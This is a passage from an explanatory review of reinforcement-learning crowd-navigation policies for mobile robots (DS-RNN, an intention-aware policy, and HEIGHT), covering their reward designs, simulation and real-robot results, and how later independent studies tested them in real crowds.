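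In simulations with six people, the robot succeeded in 91% of 500 episodes. Similar networks with the same limited view but no such training succeeded in 79% and 82%, and a version that saw everything succeeded in 97%.

The inferred maps were hardly better than the partial ones and scored almost the same for hidden areas. The researchers say this is because the network concentrates on people who might get in the robot's way. Navigation clearly improved, but this doesn't show that the robot can reliably locate hidden people. In simulation, the pedestrians followed ORCA and ignored the robot. The researchers describe a single case with a real TurtleBot, in which three people suddenly turned right and the robot correctly inferred that someone was hidden on the left. They planned to test the method on recordings of larger real crowds.

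### Eighteen runs in a small room

The team also ran the intention-aware policy on a TurtleBot 2i, and this time reported a success rate. A laser scanner and a standard detection program located people, and a tracking camera followed the robot's position. The robot crossed a five-metre by five-metre indoor space with one to four people. With four people, the space was slightly more crowded than the simulator with 20, but the people walked slowly because the robot's top speed was half a metre per second.

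The robot succeeded in 15 of 18 runs, or 83%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 94%. In the three failures, the robot turned too sharply and hit a wall, so it apparently never hit a person. But 18 runs without such a collision would not be surprising even if the robot hit someone in one run out of ten on average.

The people in the room were members of the lab, who knew more about the robot than a passer-by would. The team did not test another method for comparison or report how participants felt about the robot's behaviour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated pedestrians are "far from realistic" and that real people do react to robots.

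The robot collided with walls because the team had removed everything except people from the laser data before passing it to the policy, and the simulator where the robot learned to navigate had no walls.

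## 2024–2026: corridors, furniture and unrehearsed crowds

The lab's third policy, HEIGHT (Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer), accounts for walls and furniture as well as people, which the intention-aware policy could not do. The team posted the first version of the paper in November 2024, and a journal accepted a revised version in November 2025. By then Liu had finished her doctorate and become a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, and two colleagues there had joined as co-authors.

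### Circles for people, points for walls

DS-RNN can handle a wall only if someone describes it as a row of small circles, as though people were standing there. Raw laser readings avoid that, but they mix people and furniture in one scan, so the network has to learn to tell them apart. In the workshop paper *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping people and furniture separate, and HEIGHT does the same.

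The network receives each person as a circle with a position and a velocity, which standard detection software supplies. It receives obstacles as a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces around the robot. These points come from a map rather than from the robot's laser scanner. The team maps the building in advance, merging small obstacles into simpler shapes. As the robot drives, its software estimates the robot's position on the map, traces rays outward from it, and records where each ray meets an obstacle.

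This point cloud excludes people, so they can't obscure the walls behind them. The team could also train the policy with less compute, since the simulator didn't need realistic laser readings or human bodies. However, the point cloud includes only the furniture on the robot's map, so if someone moves a chair, the network still receives its old position.

In the workshop paper's simulations, with two to four people and seven to nine obstacles, the robot succeeded in 75% of 500 episodes. A version that received the coordinates of each obstacle's corners succeeded in 63%, and one that received a single laser scan of everything succeeded in 58%. The last version also lacked an attention mechanism, so the scan may not explain the whole gap.

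HEIGHT keeps the intention-aware policy's two stages of attention, first between people and then between the robot and each person. A small convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring points, condenses the point cloud into a short list of numbers. The recurrent network receives this list along with the information about people and the robot. The workshop version had a third attention stage that related people to obstacles, and adding it to robot–human attention raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. The team tried a similar stage in HEIGHT but left it out because it made no difference.

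The reward has changed too. With $d_t$ now the gap to the nearest person or obstacle, $g_t$ the distance to the goal and $\omega_t$ the robot's turning speed, each step earns:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}20 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal}\\ -20 & \text{if it hits a person or an obstacle}\\ d_t-0.25 & \text{if } 0<d_t<0.25\\ 4\,(g_{t-1}-g_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\;\;-\;0.05\,\omega_t^2\;-\;0.025$$

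The penalty for a collision equals the reward for arriving, whereas in DS-RNN it was twice as large. The last term is a small penalty for each step, which lasts a tenth of a second. Waiting four seconds for someone to pass adds up to a penalty of 1, the same size as the reward for 25 centimetres of progress. Waiting is often worthwhile when a person is in the way, because the person will move on, but never when the obstacle is a wall. In one test episode, the robot drove around a long, thin wall but stopped for a pedestrian and continued once the way was clear.

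The team dropped both the forecasts of where people will walk and the reward's penalty for entering someone's predicted path. They did not include the intention-aware policy in their comparisons, so the results can't show how the change affected the robot's performance.

### Pedestrians who sometimes give way

In the main simulator used to train HEIGHT, 80% of the moving people ignore the robot and 20% react to it. In the DS-RNN tests, all of them ignored it. The team wanted enough reactive people to resemble a real crowd, but not so many that the robot could earn a high reward by forcing everyone to yield. The network receives no information about who will give way, so a robot that counts on a person doing so will usually be wrong.

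For its trials in busy public places, the team built simulations in which everyone reacts to the robot and stays farther from it than before. They explain that real pedestrians are usually cautious around a robot. Simulated people outside the 120° view of the robot's camera also freeze if they are about to collide with the robot, and stay still until it is far enough away. This presumably keeps training from penalizing the robot for collisions it could not foresee.

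In 2020 the team had warned about this setting, a crowd in which everyone yields. They describe the resulting behaviour as careful, but they did not compare robots trained in the two kinds of crowd. Stratton and colleagues found in Michigan that people are not always so cautious.

### Tests among boxes

The main simulation takes place in a 12-metre square with scattered rectangular obstacles and goals five to six metres away. People walk at about half a metre per second to match the slow robot. The team trained each learned method for 200 million time steps, ten times as many as for the intention-aware policy, then tested every method on the same 500 new episodes in each of five conditions.

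Of the rival methods, HomoGAT is the most similar to HEIGHT. It receives the same information but uses a single attention network for people, robot and obstacles alike. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the share of episodes that ended in a collision with a person, both in per cent:

| People and obstacles | HEIGHT | HomoGAT | DS-RNN | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 people, 8–12 obstacles (as in training) | 88 / 9 | 86 / 13 | 80 / 11 | 34 / 31 |
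| 0–4 people, 8–12 obstacles | 97 / 2 | 95 / 3 | 72 / 7 | 42 / 11 |
| 10–14 people, 8–12 obstacles | 78 / 19 | 72 / 23 | 76 / 16 | 26 / 41 |
| 5–9 people, 3–7 obstacles | 90 / 9 | 88 / 10 | 66 / 20 | 42 / 30 |
| 5–9 people, 13–17 obstacles | 84 / 7 | 80 / 11 | 71 / 9 | 30 / 24 |

HEIGHT had the highest success rate in every condition. Its two-point lead over HomoGAT in the first row could easily be chance, but it was ahead in all five rows, by about three points on average. Handling the types of interaction separately therefore seems to help a little.

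Much of HEIGHT's improvement over DS-RNN comes from hitting fewer obstacles. In the training conditions, 3% of HEIGHT's episodes ended in a collision with an obstacle, compared with 9% of DS-RNN's, while collisions with people fell only from 11% to 9%. In the densest crowd, HEIGHT hit people more often than DS-RNN did, in 19% of episodes compared with 16%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to think that HEIGHT is safer for people in a crowd that dense.

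The success rate in the training conditions was 52% without attention and 88% with both kinds. Either kind alone produced most of that improvement, with a rate of 85% for robot–human attention and 87% for human–human attention.

The team found two typical causes of failure. Sometimes a pedestrian reached a goal and abruptly set off in a new direction. At other times people blocked almost every path, and the robot was too slow to switch to one that was still open.

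These success rates are probably slightly too high. For each learned method, the team ran five saved versions of the network from the end of training on the test episodes and reported the one with the highest success rate. If the five results were independent, picking the best would add about 1.7 points by luck. The true effect is probably smaller, because the versions came from the last 6,000 steps of training and must have been very similar. All the learned methods had the same advantage, but ORCA did not.

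### Out of the simulator

The team compared its own method with two others on a TurtleBot: the standard navigation software that many research robots use, and DRL-VO, a learned policy from another group. It ran the tests in a narrow hallway with one or two people and in a lounge with one to six. The people walked set routes to keep the comparison fair, but could react to the robot as they liked. Some passers-by who didn't know about the experiment also wandered in.

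In the hallway, HEIGHT succeeded in all 18 runs, the standard software in 13 and DRL-VO in nine. With so few runs, HEIGHT's true success rate there could still be as low as about 82%. In the lounge, HEIGHT and the standard software each succeeded in 10 of 12 runs, and DRL-VO in eight. HEIGHT's two lounge failures were collisions, which the team attributes to tables and chairs that had moved since the map was made. The team suggests using live laser readings in future, which would have shown the new positions.

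They then tested a larger robot, a Clearpath Jackal, among unrehearsed crowds of 14 to 25 people in an atrium and more than 35 outdoors. In sparse crowds, the robot went around people at a generous distance, which also kept them in its camera's view. In dense crowds, it stopped, turned until it faced a gap, and moved off after people had passed. Outdoors, it sometimes joined a stream of people going its way. The team doesn't report the number of runs, the success rate or the number of collisions for either place.

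*Social robot navigation*, a 2025 review of learned methods by Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, distinguishes demonstrations, which offer a proof of concept, from repeatable lab studies and from field studies among uninstructed people in public. By these definitions, the hallway and lounge trials are a small lab study. The atrium and outdoor runs had the setting of a field study, but as reported they count as demonstrations.

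The team had trained the policy in simulations of the hallway, the lounge and the atrium, with pedestrian routes based on how people moved through the real sites. They acknowledge that they need to fine-tune the policy in a simulation of each new site before using it there. A hospital that bought such a robot would need a map and a simulation of its building, as well as further training for the robot, and might have to repeat some of this if it moved the furniture.

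The team also admits that HEIGHT has no explicit mechanism for social awareness and that they did not measure it. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), which grew out of a symposium, lists eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (whether people can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and suitability to the context. HEIGHT's results cover collisions, timeouts, travel time and path length, so they directly measure only safety. The 2022 tests included two measures of politeness.

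### What other groups found

Several groups have since run the lab's policies in crowds that the lab did not design. Yao and colleagues, who call the intention-aware policy CrowdNav++, changed the simulated pedestrians after training so that some rushed, some followed a different rule of movement, and some walked in groups. They report that their own method, which allows for errors in its forecasts, stayed reliable while competing methods became significantly worse.

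In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the lab's trained intention-aware policy, without retraining it, using recordings of real pedestrians from five scenes with at least five people present at a time. The robot made 500 runs under each of two conditions. In the first, simulated pedestrians started and finished where the recorded ones had, but ORCA controlled their movement and they reacted to the robot. The policy succeeded in every run. In the second, the pedestrians replayed their recorded paths without reacting to the robot. The policy succeeded in 55% of these runs and collided in 44%. When ORCA steered the robot instead, it succeeded in 61%, and a planner that assumed people would keep a constant velocity succeeded in 76%.

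The lab had trained this policy among people who ignored it, so a lack of reactions alone cannot explain the fall. Real people's movements and the robot itself probably both contributed. The policy chooses velocities in any direction, but this robot had to turn before it could move sideways, so Zhu and colleagues converted the policy's commands. They also tried retraining the policy for such a robot, with worse results.

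A second study using the same recordings, Wang and Steinfeld's *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation* (2026), got very different results. An adapted version of the policy succeeded in 98% of runs with replayed pedestrians and 100% with reactive ones. Allan Wang worked on both studies. The robot in this one could travel at 1.75 metres per second, compared with 1 metre per second in the other, and apparently did not have to turn before moving in a new direction. A robot slower than the people around it has little chance of escaping a group that will not make way. The contrast suggests that a success rate for the policy means little without details of the robot's speed and steering.

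HEIGHT did badly in a harder setting. In *Following Is All You Need*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrained it from the lab's public code and tested it on drone recordings of a campus promenade, a crossing and a roundabout, where nobody reacted to the robot. They let each run continue after a collision and counted the frames, at 30 per second, in which the robot overlapped something. On the promenade, HEIGHT averaged 606 frames, about 20 seconds of a 56-second run, compared with eight frames for ORCA. HEIGHT tended to drive in a curve and collided heavily with a wall. At the crossing, it averaged 171 frames and ORCA averaged none.

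This count makes one long scrape along a wall look like hundreds of accidents. The scenes were also very different from HEIGHT's usual training, with bicycles, cars and journeys several times longer than six metres. Even so, the failure supports the team's warning about fine-tuning for each site, and it involved walls, which HEIGHT was supposed to handle.

Other work has looked at how the robot treats people on the way. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) kept the intention-aware network and the lab's simulator but changed the reward. They surrounded each simulated person with a field of discomfort that fades with distance, following the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of personal space. If $C_t$ is the discomfort around the robot at time $t$, the extra reward is:

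$$r_{\text{prox},t}=-15\,(C_t-C_{t-1})$$

The robot earns reward for moving away from discomfort and loses it for moving into it. With 15 pedestrians, this change raised the success rate from 83% to 87% and cut the time the robot spent within 45 centimetres of someone from 11.1% to 6.6%. In a corridor-like layout, the average closest approach grew from 16 to 67 centimetres, while the success rate hardly changed. Soualhi and colleagues chose their measures to follow the evaluation guidelines. Their experiment shows that the same network can learn to keep more distance when rewarded for doing so. It doesn't show that their reward is better than the lab's penalty for entering predicted paths, because the reward they started from had no social term.

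However, more distance may not be what people want. Wang and Steinfeld also tested the adapted intention-aware policy on a real robot and compared it with their own planner, which treats each group of people as a single shape and keeps well away from it. Six students walked in pairs across a ten-metre room and rated each robot for comfort and naturalness. When their paths crossed the robot's, they preferred the cautious planner. Under the lab's policy, the robot often cut in front of them, which the 2022 penalty was meant to discourage.

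The ratings reversed when the robot travelled with one pair and towards the other two. The lab's policy followed the pair ahead and passed between the two approaching pairs, while the cautious planner swung wide around everyone. The students rated the cautious planner lower on both counts, and some said they found it hard to predict where the robot was going.
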